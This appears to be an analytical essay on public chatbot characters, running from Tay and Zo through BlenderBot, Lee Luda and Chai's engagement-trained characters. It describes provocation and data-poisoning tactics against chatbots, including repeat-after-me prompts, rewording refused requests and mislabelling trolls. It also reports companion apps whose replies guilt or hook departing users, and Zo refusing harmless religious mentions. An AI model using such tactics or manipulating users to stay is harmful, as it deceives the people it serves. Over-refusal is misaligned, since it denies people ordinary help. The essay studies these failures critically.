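Microsoft then tried a similar character on Americans, releasing Tay, which imitated a 19-year-old woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Tay was supposed to get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record its chats to tailor its speech to each person. Within hours it was denying the Holocaust, praising Hitler and insulting a well-known female game developer. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, an average of 100 a minute, too many for any team to read before they went out. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis, then got stuck posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second until the company removed it again.

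Microsoft's explanation shifted over two days. In a statement that Fortune printed on 24 March, the company said of Tay that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". A spokesperson also told eWeek that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, published *Learning from Tay's introduction*. Lee blamed a coordinated attack by "a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not identify (quoted in Durusau, 2016, *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability?*). He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a critical oversight about this one, and he took full responsibility for it.

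Other people offered explanations. Durusau guessed, as his title suggests, that Tay did not understand what it was saying. By December, Fortune was saying that Tay had absorbed racist conversations and so spoken more and more like them. Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* gave two causes: Tay took in new information immediately, and its "repeat after me" function let users dictate tweets.

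Repeating a sentence on request and learning it are different faults. If a character repeats a sentence because a user asked it to, the operator has lost control of that one message, but the character's answers to other users don't change. If it has learned the sentence, it can use it in replies to people who never asked for it. To show that Tay had learned, someone would have had to ask it the same question before and after the hostile messages, from an account that had sent none of them. The press coverage relied on single tweets instead.

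There is good evidence that many of Tay's worst tweets were text that a user had told it to repeat, although outsiders disagreed about whether Microsoft had built that ability in deliberately. But repetition doesn't explain why Tay answered "It was made up" when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened. Tay could have learned this from other users that day, or the reply could have come from its public training data or from earlier messages in the same exchange. Microsoft's first statement makes learning plausible, but it doesn't show that hostile users changed how Tay answered everybody else. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the popular story that Twitter taught Tay to be a racist in a day.

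Tay is the standard example of coordinated provocation. The general methods are simple. Users ask the character to repeat something, put an offensive assumption into a question and hope it agrees, or reword a refused message until one version works. If the character can learn from users, they also teach it what to say. Working as a group saves each user most of the effort, because one person can find the wording and the others can copy it. Twitter made this more rewarding because Tay's replies were public and a screenshot could leave out the request that had produced them.

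Some coverage contrasted Tay with the "nicer" XiaoIce, as Santa Clara University recounts. It is tempting to conclude that Chinese users were nicer too. But XiaoIce's developers had found enough swearing and bullying in people's conversations to sort users by it, and they filtered old exchanges before reusing them. (Their paper describes the system as of 2018, so it can't settle how good the filtering was when Tay came out.)

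### Avoiding topics, or approving what the character keeps

Microsoft released its next English-language character, Zo, in December 2016, at first only on the messaging app Kik. Zo declined to discuss politics or racism from the start, as BloombergQuint's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* noted. Refusing these topics removes the easiest targets for provocation, and an operator can do it without teaching the program to tell a slur from a remark about someone's family.

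Blocking a topic also means that the character can't tell provocation from ordinary conversation. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, who tested Zo for over a year for Quartz, told it that she sometimes got bullied, and it replied with sympathy. When she said she got bullied for being Muslim, Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also brushed off a mention of a bar mitzvah, but not a plan to go to church on Sunday. If she kept pressing, Zo left the conversation, in one case with "like im better than u bye". These are one journalist's examples, so they don't show how often ordinary users ran into the problem, but they do show that a Jewish or Muslim teenager could set off the block by describing an ordinary weekend.

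A Microsoft spokesperson told Quartz that the company used "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation" and was still refining Zo's boundaries. Shortly after Quartz asked about particular terms, Zo became less sensitive to some of them, including Iraq and Iran. The bar mitzvah rule stayed in place, and Microsoft would not explain it.

Zo also failed at times to avoid sensitive subjects. In 2017 it told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent" and offered an opinion on the capture of Osama bin Laden. According to Entrepreneur, Microsoft said it had corrected the behaviour and, unlike with Tay, did not blame an organised group. Zo was therefore refusing people who meant no harm while still giving offence when nobody was attacking it. Changing the number of blocked words could not have fixed both faults, since blocking more would have made Zo refuse more harmless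 messages and blocking fewer would have let more offensive replies through.

Pandorabots limited what users could teach Mitsuku, a prize-winning character by the programmer Steve Worswick. Mitsuku could remember what a user told it within that user's conversation, but a person had to approve anything it kept for all users. Lauren Kunze, the company's chief executive, told Quartz that trolls on the message board 4chan had organised several attempts to corrupt Mitsuku, all of which failed. This is the operator's own account, but it is believable because repeating a lie would not get it past a reviewer who had already recognised it.

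The rule would not have stopped a user from getting Tay to repeat a slur, because a chatbot can repeat a phrase without storing it. The rule protects later users, so an operator still needs another way to control what the character says to the current one. Approval is also slow. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each of SimSimi's 141.6 million taught pairs, reviewing them all would take about 393,000 hours, or nearly 220 years of full-time work. An operator of that size has to limit contributions or have software do most of the checking. Chkroun and Azaria (2018) tried using software in *Did I Say Something Wrong?*, which presents a method for detecting malicious teachers of a user-taught chatbot.

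Worswick dealt with abusive users separately. He told Experience Magazine (2020) that he first had Mitsuku respond patiently, but this encouraged the bullies because they felt they had found a weak victim. He then gave people five warnings, each with a siren, before banning them for a few days. He did this partly because he couldn't learn how to improve the character from a log of twenty messages repeating the same swear word.

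### Darth Vader, nine years later

On 16 May 2025 Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its online game *Fortnite*. Players who defeated him could recruit him to their squad and speak to him. He ran on Google's Gemini and voice software from ElevenLabs, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. He spoke in the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones, with the family's consent.

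Players got Fortnite's AI Darth Vader to swear within an hour of his release. Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Fortnite's AI Darth Vader Has Only Been Live For An Hour* describes a clip in which a streamer asked him about some food and included a swear word in the question. Vader repeated the question, including the swear word, and then scolded her for speaking like a common thug. In other clips he appeared to use an anti-gay slur, as Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports, and made offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people. He could have done all of this without learning anything from earlier players. The swearing, at least, was close to the simplest of Tay's faults, though Vader ran on a far more capable model.

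Epic responded much faster than Microsoft had, and it did not have to withdraw the character. It said that it had pushed a fix within 30 minutes of the swearing. Nobody outside the company can confirm the exact timing, but Wutz (2025) published *Predictably, Fortnite's AI Darth Vader is already swearing* at 10:29 a.m. Eastern time, and Epic announced the fix at 11:19, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader*.

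Epic announced that "this shouldn't happen again", but PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reports that the company had to issue another fix the same day, for a reply to a player who had brought up carcinogens. A block like Zo's would probably have missed this, because hardly anyone would list carcinogens as a forbidden topic. Insider Gaming's *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* describes players finding more ways round the restrictions while Epic was still patching. Each fix shortened the time a trick worked, but Epic learned of the tricks only after players had used them and clips were on social media.

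## 2020–2023: Training on public conversations when some users are hostile

Epic's fixes limited what players could get Darth Vader to say. An operator who trains a character on what the public writes would need further protections, because hostile messages end up in the training data. Friendly messages can also cause problems if the people who wrote them never agreed to this use, as the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab found.

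In late December 2020, Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. More than 750,000 people used it within weeks. The company took it down in January after complaints that it had made bigoted remarks about sexual minorities, disabled people and the #MeToo movement, the South China Morning Post reported. On forums, some users had swapped tips for "educating" it with sexual abuse and slurs, according to *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics*.

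Luda could have made such remarks, which resemble Tay's, without learning anything from her users. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, the program chose each reply from Scatter Lab's database of 100 million messages that women in their twenties had sent on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app. An ugly answer may therefore have been a message a real woman once wrote to a friend, which happened to match a user's leading question.

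Scatter Lab had collected the messages through two of its other apps. To train Luda, it used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. It had also posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub along with 1,431 messages, which revealed 22 first names, 34 places and who was dating whom. On 28 April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator found eight violations and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900). The apps' terms had mentioned "New Service Development", but the regulator decided that users could not have guessed from this phrase that their private chats would be used to train a chatbot.

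Scatter Lab had already decided to discard the database and the trained model once the investigations were over (Koo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*). Users' claims may cost the company more than the regulator's penalties. In June 2025 a Seoul court rejected its defence that it had disguised the data well enough and that the training counted as scientific research (Hogan Lovells, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*). The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person, and the company appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). At the lowest award, payments to about a thousand plaintiffs would exceed the penalties.

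### BlenderBot 3 asks the public to teach it

On 5 August 2022, Meta opened a website where adults in the United States could talk to BlenderBot 3, a character that could search the web and keep notes on what users told it. Visitors first had to accept terms that let Meta publish selected conversations with identifying details removed, and they could untick a box to exclude a conversation.

Meta already had training conversations from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *BlenderBot 3* that such conversations reflect the workers' instructions more than the interests of people who use a chatbot for their own reasons. Meta therefore put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every reply on the website. After a thumbs-down, the user could choose a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude", and BlenderBot apologised and sometimes asked what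 it could have done better.

The BlenderBot model didn't change while people were talking to it. Meta planned to retrain it in large batches, which left time to look for bad data. A safety classifier and a keyword list checked each user message, and each reply before the user saw it. If either flagged something, BlenderBot changed the subject.

Meta brought in the first visitors with a small advertising campaign. Crowdworkers rated 31% of these visitors' messages as poor quality. About 42% of the poor messages (13% of all messages) were rude or inappropriate, and most of the rest were off topic or made no sense. Shuster and colleagues also found that people who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another.

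Press coverage after the launch brought in a different crowd. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, recall many conversations about divisive politics and about Meta and its chief executive, and write that earlier visitors had been much less hostile. Crowdworkers' ratings don't clearly show this change. The crowdworkers rated 10.3% of human messages in the later sample inappropriate, a slightly smaller share than before, though they were choosing from a different list of faults. The setting also seems to affect how people behave. In LIGHT, a text-adventure game by some of the same researchers, users were scored on how well they played a character, and most behaved well.

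### Telling helpers from trolls

Meta's team wanted software that could keep useful contributions and discard hostile ones. To compare methods, Ju, Xu and colleagues built a test called SafetyMix (*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, 2022). SafetyMix reduces the problem to labelling messages "safe" or "unsafe". Users supply and label messages, a classifier trains on them, and the researchers then try it on 1,000 messages whose correct labels they know.

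Crowdworkers wrote the messages for an earlier project, but the users were invented, with about ten messages each. Helpers labeled their messages correctly, while trolls mislabeled some or all of theirs in a set pattern. The researchers added the false labels themselves, so they could check exactly which ones a filter caught. Each training set had only 200 messages, which made a fairly easy task hard enough to reveal differences between the methods. In the tests with trolls, half the users were helpers and half were trolls of a single type.

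A filter has to detect false labels without access to the correct ones. Ju and colleagues split the training messages into several parts, trained a classifier on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeated this until every message had a prediction, and treated a user's label as suspect if it differed from the prediction.

A message filter drops every message with a suspect label. A user filter drops everything from anyone who has too many suspect labels. The combined filter first drops everything from the worst users, then the suspect messages of everyone else.

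Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method that takes the author's record into account without banning anyone. It starts with a trust score for each message:

f(x) = y p + (1 − y)(1 − p).

Here p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that message x is unsafe, and y is 1 if the user marked it unsafe and 0 if the user marked it safe. So f is simply the probability that the classifier gives to the label the user chose. The final score mixes this with the author's record:

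score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g.

The record, g, is the average of f over the author's other messages. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the message itself counts. The program drops any message that scores below a threshold.

Suppose α and the threshold are both 0.5. Somebody writes "Your teachers must have been very patient" and marks it safe. The classifier assigns a 40% chance that it is unsafe, so f is 0.6 and the message would pass on its own.

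- Dana's other messages have an average trust score of 0.9. If she wrote the remark, it scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75 and stays in.
- Karl has marked "good morning" as unsafe and several plain insults as safe, and his average is 0.2. If he wrote it, the same remark scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 and the program drops it.

A user with a good record can also get a bad message into the training data. With these settings, Dana could mislabel a message and it would still be included as long as f was at least 0.1. A patient troll could build up such a record by behaving well for a month. The trolls in SafetyMix don't do this, since each type behaves the same way throughout.

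### What the filters caught

The table gives the final classifiers' error rates, weighting safe and unsafe messages equally, so guessing would produce an error of about 50%. Crowdworkers wrote the "subtle" messages to be hard for a classifier to judge, such as an insult with no rude words.

| Type of troll | Messages | Labels | No filter | Message filter | Combined filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
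| Ordinary | Plain | 80% reversed | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| Master | Subtle | 80% reversed | 29% | 18% | 11% |
| Lazy | Plain | 80% random | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Safe | Both | All "safe" | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| Unsafe | Both | All "unsafe" | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| Gaslight | Subtle, all unsafe | All "safe" | 21% | 31% | 28% |

With helpers only, standard training gave an error of 4%. Ordinary trolls raised this to 31%, and the combined filter reduced it to 12%. That is close to the 8% that Ju and colleagues got by using their knowledge of which users were trolls. The soft score did nearly as well as the combined filter, with an error of 15%.

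Ju and colleagues conclude that an operator needs to look at users as well as messages, but their results support this only for methods that do both. Removing users entirely gave an error of 23% with ordinary trolls, worse than the message filter. These trolls still label a fifth of the messages correctly, and the classifier missed them when it had only 200 messages to learn from.

The combined filter caught 83% of the bad examples from ordinary trolls, but only 54% of the examples it discarded were bad. An operator with millions of messages can lose some good ones without much harm, provided they don't all come from the same sort of person. SafetyMix is based on the assumption that each message is either safe or unsafe and that a sincere user knows which. Cobot's trainers in LambdaMOO, however, were expressing tastes, and a filter that penalized disagreement with the majority might have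 removed sincere residents with unusual tastes.

None of the filters helped against gaslight trolls, who send only subtle unsafe messages and mark them all safe. The combined filter had an error of 28%, against 21% with no filter. A filter can do harm here because the classifier that checks the labels also learns from the trolls that subtle offence is safe. It therefore accepts the trolls' labels and is more likely to flag a message that a helper has correctly marked unsafe, which the filter then deletes. In a set of 200 messages, about 100 are offensive messages marked safe, and perhaps ten are helpers' messages correctly marked unsafe, if helpers send unsafe messages as often as they occur in the source data. Losing even five of those ten would hurt, because training uses safe and unsafe examples about equally often and would have to keep repeating the remaining five.

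Ju and colleagues suggest part of this explanation themselves, pointing to lopsided labels and the lack of correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse. This fits the message filter's results well, since that filter caught only 12% of the gaslight trolls' messages and 71% of what it removed was harmless. But it doesn't explain why the error still rose to 38% with the user filter, which caught 63% of the trolls' messages and removed nothing else in this setting.

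Ordinary chat data has the same defect as data from gaslight trolls. People don't label their own messages, so an operator who trains a character to imitate them in effect labels everything they write as acceptable.

Ju and colleagues also tried the soft score on 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot conversations, which crowdworkers had rated. It identified bad messages better than a message-by-message score did. The safety classifier used in this test was trained before the conversations took place, so BlenderBot's visitors could not have influenced it. That may be why the method worked here after failing against gaslight trolls. An operator who can get a small set of trustworthy labels could do the same. The test measured only how well the score found bad messages, and the researchers did not train a character on the remaining ones.

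### BlenderBot 3x

In 2023, Meta trained BlenderBot 3x on the public's conversations with BlenderBot 3. Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter met that threshold. Crowdworkers rated 46% of the human messages in adversarial conversations as good, compared with 75% in the others.

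Xu and colleagues think that much of the feedback was genuine even in adversarial conversations, but the crowdworker ratings they collected suggest that a thumbs-up was a weaker sign of a good reply there. In standard conversations, crowdworkers disliked 15.2% of the replies with no feedback and 8.3% of those with a thumbs-up. The corresponding figures in adversarial conversations were 23.4% and 19.1%.

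Users had rated only about one reply in 25. To get a judgement on every reply, the team trained a reward model to predict whether a person would call it good or bad. Xu and colleagues tested several versions on replies about which three crowdworkers had all agreed:

- The version trained on 94,428 thumbs from users was right 80.7% of the time.
- When the team first dropped all feedback from users whose thumbs disagreed too often with the predictions, accuracy rose to 82.0%.
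- A version trained on 22,928 ratings from crowdworkers reached 88.8%.
- Adding the filtered thumbs to the crowdworkers' ratings brought it to 89.2%.

On this test, a paid rating was far more useful than a free one, and filtering by user made only a small difference. The test favours crowdworkers' ratings, though, because it measures how well a model predicts the ratings of other crowdworkers. If visitors to the website liked a kind of joke that crowdworkers found silly, a reward model that had learned to rate those jokes highly would score worse.

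The team then used the reward model to label BlenderBot's old replies and trained the character to imitate the good ones. For each word in a bad reply, the training picked another word to which BlenderBot gave a high probability at that point, and made it more probable than the original. Xu and colleagues first compared different kinds of training data on a small version of BlenderBot with three billion parameters. They scored its replies with the reward model and by how many words they shared with replies that lab members had written.

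| Training data added to BlenderBot 3 | Replies scored good | Word overlap with lab's replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| The same, plus all users' messages | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| The same, plus all BlenderBot's replies | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| The same, plus replies with users' thumbs | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| The same, plus replies labelled by a reward model trained on thumbs | 89.5% | 16.8 |
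| The same, plus replies labelled by the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| A second round of the last method | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Training BlenderBot to imitate its users made it worse, which is unsurprising given that many of them wrote low-quality messages. Training it directly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped slightly by one measure and hurt by the other. The same kind of feedback was much more useful when it was used to train a reward model, which then labelled the remaining replies. The full reward model, also trained on data from crowdworkers and existing safety data, did better still.

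The middle column flatters the methods that use the full reward model, because the same model did the marking. The word overlap is a more independent check, and it also shows the value of the bad examples. When the team kept only the replies that the full reward model had labelled good, the score was almost the same at 90.3%, but the overlap dropped from 17.5 to 16.6. (Neither measure would reveal a character that had learned to flatter people, a fault that OpenAI later linked to thumbs feedback.)

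Training with the reward model's labels did not make BlenderBot safer. In the most hostile conversations, its share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the labels reflected many things besides safety, and that some of the replies labelled good were unsafe.

They then tried to teach the small model when to change the subject. Training it to answer dangerous messages with one stock sentence raised the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations to 99.4%. But the model began using the sentence everywhere, and the share of replies scored good fell to 39.7%. Zo's blocked topics had caused the same problem. They solved it by varying the sentence so that it mentioned the topic, and by adding examples of harmless conversations in which changing the subject was the wrong answer. Safe replies then reached 99.6%, and the share scored good returned to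 90.4%. BlenderBot could therefore refuse more dangerous messages without refusing more harmless ones.

Meta trained the full-sized BlenderBot 3x in three rounds. After each of the first two, the new model generated new replies for the reward model to score. In 213 conversations without unsafe messages, crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the old model's replies as good, compared with 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after the successive rounds. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

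Visitors to the website also preferred the new model, though less decisively. They gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its replies and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for the old model. They marked the new model's replies as nonsensical slightly more often than the old model's, while crowdworkers found the opposite. The website figures for the two models come from only 957 conversations, so small differences like this one may be due to chance.

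Meta also used its research on trolls when choosing replies for the full-sized model to imitate. It left out replies from users whose conversations also contained unsafe examples. The published comparisons vary the number of training rounds but not this filter, so they don't show how much it helped. Users of other characters also can't tell whether an operator weighs their feedback based on their past behavior, because a thumbs-down looks the same to them whether or not the operator discards it.

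## 2023–2024: Choosing characters by how long users keep talking

Meta had paid crowdworkers to supplement the ratings from BlenderBot's visitors. Chai Research, a start-up from Cambridge, England, runs an app where people chat with characters who act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. It paid no one to label the characters' replies, and instead treated whatever a user did next as a judgement on the last reply. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*.

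The characters ran on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Chai had fine-tuned it on novels, because ordinary chat data made it bland. To train a reward model, the team collected 50 million examples, each a conversation cut off after one of the character's replies. It tried three ways of labelling that reply good or bad:

- The reply was good if the user went on to send at least a certain number of messages. Requiring two worked better than requiring one.
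- The reply was bad if the user pressed the "retry" button, which asks for a different one.
- The reply was good if the user gave it enough stars. The app asked for a rating, from one star to four, on 5% of replies.

Suppose a user and Bram, the invented baker, write six messages each before she closes the app. If a reply counts as good only when she sends at least two more messages after it, Bram's first four replies are good and his last two are bad. If retried replies also count as bad, and she pressed "retry" on his third, that one is bad too.

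The reward model learned to predict the label from the reply and the text just before it. In live use, GPT-J wrote four drafts of Bram's next reply, and the reward model estimated each draft's chance of earning a good label. If the estimates were 0.58, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.49, the user saw only the second draft. GPT-J didn't change during these tests. Chai planned to retrain both models, in turn, on the latest conversations.

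Choosing from sixteen drafts made conversations about 14% longer than choosing from four, but Chai stayed with four because sixteen cost more and took longer. When the team added an artificial one-second delay, conversations got 3% shorter.

### What the tests found

Chai A/B tested each version against the same character without a reward model, comparing average conversation length over at least twelve hours. When a version beat the previous best, Chai ran a longer test with two groups of at least 10,000 new users and counted how many kept returning over the next thirty days.

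Irvine and colleagues report in their summary that conversations grew by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. The largest increase in conversation length among the tests they describe in detail is 54%, and that version also had a differently tuned character model. The retention increase is relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, about 13% were.

One thirty-day test compared reward models trained on different labels:

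| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the difference between the last two rows may be chance. But the version that lengthened conversations most brought the fewest people back. This is a problem for Chai's procedure, which used conversation length to choose which versions to test for retention. A version that lengthened conversations by 3.6% would probably have failed that first test, even though it was about twice as good at bringing people back as the one that lengthened them by 23.6%.

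Star ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four stars made no measurable difference. Models trained to avoid the lowest ratings lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%.

On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but about one in a thousand had more than 5,000. A few conversations that long can dominate the average conversation length, as they can with XiaoIce's turns per session, and counting more conversations doesn't stabilize it. Chai therefore left out every conversation of more than 100 messages. This stabilizes the average, but the average now falls if a better character extends a conversation from 90 messages to 110, because that conversation is no longer counted.

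### Three models playing one character

Chai next tried switching models during a conversation. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe software that picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. Each model received the whole conversation, including the other two models' replies as the character, so its own replies could combine their styles with its own.

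To compare versions, Lu and colleagues define retention on day k as

R(k) = S(k) / N,

where N is the number of new users who were given that version and S(k) is the number of them who used it on day k. Dividing this by the figure for a comparison group gives the retention ratio:

q(k) = R_test(k) / R_control(k).

A holiday or a burst of publicity affects both groups, so most of its effect cancels out.

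Lu and colleagues found that retention roughly follows a power law:

R(k) = R(1) × k^(−b).

The number b, which is positive, sets how fast people drift away. (The paper prints the formula as R(1)/k^(−β). With a positive β, that would mean more people came back every day, so β has to be negative and b is −β.) Taking logarithms gives

log R(k) = log R(1) − b log k,

which is a straight line with slope −b if both axes are logarithmic. An operator can fit the line to a month of data and summarise a character with two numbers, where the line starts and how steeply it falls.

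Suppose 30% of new users return on day 1. With b at 0.5, the share who return on day 30 is 0.30/30^0.5, or about 5.5%. With b at 0.4, it is about 7.7%.

| | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 30% | 11.3% | 5.5% |
| b = 0.4 | 30% | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| Retention ratio | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.41 |

The two characters look identical on day 1, but a month later one has 40% more of its users left. In the earlier Chai experiments, Irvine and colleagues found that retention gains grew linearly with the logarithm of the number of days, which is roughly what a small difference in b produces. Under exponential decay, which they inferred from this pattern, the gain would instead start slowly and then speed up.

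On day 20, the blend beat each of its three models on both retention and time spent. It also beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had 175 billion parameters to the three small models' combined 25 billion. Only one small model ran at a time, so a reply took about a twentieth of the computing GPT-3.5 needed.

The comparison between the blend and its parts is more convincing than the one with GPT-3.5, because Chai had fine-tuned all three small models and given each a reward model. Chai accessed GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid service, apparently without fine-tuning or a reward model, so that result may have more to do with tuning than with size. The paper is also inconsistent. Lu and colleagues give the size of each group as at least 10,000 in one place and 5,000 in another. Their published slopes imply that Vicuna, one of the three small models, would overtake the blend within about a month, but they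 estimate around a year.

They think the blend won because it combined the strengths of three models. It may also have won because a character who changes a little from turn to turn is harder to predict. Testing the blend against a single model with more random replies could have helped separate the two explanations.

### Which traits went with returning users

Chai's tests show which version people came back to, but not what they liked about it. In *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations* (2024), Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked for the traits behind retention on a different role-play platform. They picked 53 pairs of models from A/B tests run between 25 July and 25 November 2023. In each pair, one model had kept more of its users than the other on at least six days out of seven. They sampled 1,000 conversations from each model, involving 37,752 users and 8,115 characters in all.

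The team scored each model on nine traits. Software measured the simple ones, such as words per reply, and GPT-4 rated the others from short excerpts. To test whether a trait was associated with retention, the team averaged the difference in trait score between the stronger and weaker models across all pairs. It then swapped the "stronger" and "weaker" labels at random 100,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

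Five traits were significantly more common in the stronger models: long replies, repetition, descriptions of actions and surroundings ("I walk towards you"), expressing feelings and opinions as a person would, and staying true to the character's personality. Varied vocabulary, empathy, taking initiative, and getting the facts of the character's life right made no significant difference.

The surprising result was the one for repetition. Zhang and colleagues noticed that most of the repetition was in the descriptions rather than the speech, and they suggest that it kept the scene steady from one reply to the next. They explain the result for empathy by noting that users often act out emotions as part of the story. For example, a user playing a wounded knight may prefer an enemy who laughs at him.

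Making every reply longer might well not keep more users. Longer replies have more room for description and opinion, and the study tested each trait separately, so it can't show which one mattered. Zhang and colleagues warn that they found correlations, not causes. Their selection method also excluded any pair in which one model wrote far longer replies but kept no more users. Some pairs could also have qualified by luck. If two models were equally good and the days were independent, one or the other would still win at least six days out of seven about one time in eight.

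### From "users stay longer" to "the character is better"

Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a character captivating will talk to it for longer and are more likely to return. That is plausible, but an operator who measures engagement infers the reverse, that a character is good if people talk to it for a long time. This inference can be wrong because people can stay for other reasons or leave a character that is good.

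The winner of one of these A/B tests is the better version only for people who had downloaded Chai. The heaviest users also supply most of the training data, because a conversation of 500 messages contains about 250 replies to label, while a conversation of ten contains five. Unless the operator corrects for this, the reward model mainly learns what keeps the heaviest users talking.

Users who leave can also distort the average number of messages per user. If 80 of 100 new users write 5 messages each and the other 20 write 40 each, the average is 12. If a new version annoys 60 of the 80 lighter users so much that they leave without writing anything, the average among those who remain is 22.5, and the character seems almost twice as engaging. The average across everyone who was given the new version is 9. Chai divided by everyone when it calculated retention, but not when it calculated average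 conversation length.

Even a correct count doesn't show why a user left. If Bram explains how to rescue a loaf and the user leaves to bake it, his last two replies count as bad, as they would if he had bored her.

Everyone in Chai's longer tests was a new user and both versions were equally unfamiliar, so novelty matters less than one might expect. But thirty days is too short to show whether users would still like the same character in the sixth month, when they may be bored, as Cobot's audience perhaps was.

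Some users may keep talking without wanting to. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes compulsive role-play, compulsive use of companions and endless rounds of questions, and points to features that prolong sessions, such as limitless topics. A user who returns every night and wishes she didn't raises retention as much as one who is glad to return, but an experiment can distinguish them by asking how they felt.

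### Replies that keep people from leaving

Researchers have run such experiments on the moment when a user says goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first measured how often users do so. A farewell appeared in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the service, and in more than half of the longest ones. An operator can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave.

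They then had GPT-4o pose as a user on six companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Two people judged the replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, ignored the goodbye or hinted at something the user would miss. 59% of PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative, as were 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average for these five was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellbeing app whose operator is a public benefit corporation, produced none.

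To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for fifteen minutes to a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a plain farewell or with one of five replies taken from the apps, and participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one such exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

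| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Wants "to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 0.93 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than the plain farewell. After the hint at one more thing, people sent more than fourteen times as many further messages as after the plain farewell, and they stayed for 98 seconds rather than 16. Curiosity explained much of this effect. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five replies, since people wrote back to object. Enjoyment explained none of it. When the team tested the hint again with 1,160 people, those who got it did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than those who got a plain farewell did.

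This is direct evidence against treating engagement as a measure of quality. The table also suggests that watching for unhappy customers wouldn't solve the problem. Clinging and grabbing made people want to quit, but the hint was best at keeping them talking and didn't significantly raise their intention to quit, so an operator who tracked both measures would keep it.

The experiments have limits. The participants were paid strangers. "What is it?" is an ordinary answer to someone who has one more thing to say, and of the people who wrote back after any of the five replies, 75% repeated that they were leaving. The extra time was under a minute and a half, and nobody measured whether participants returned the next day. The people who rated their intention to quit were imagining an app they had never used.

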